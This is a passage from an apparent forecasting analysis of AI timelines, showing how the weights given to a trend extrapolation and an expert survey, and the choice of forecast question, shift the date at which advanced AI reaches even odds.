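The weights in the outer rows are slightly more lopsided than the 2.8 to 1 that the XPT's four AI results justify when counted as a single piece of evidence. From the top row to the bottom, the trend's weight relative to the survey's increases ninefold, but the date moves by only a little over five years.

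The date of even odds also depends on which question is asked. The same survey's date for machines that can do every occupation is 2098. With equal weights, using that date for the survey moves even odds from 2035 to 2041. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. If the end of 2027 replaces 2031 as the trend date, equal weights with the original survey date put even odds at about the start of 2030, though this pool mixes two very different events. With weights fixed at 50% each, changing the question moves the date by more than eleven years, about twice as far as changing the weights did.
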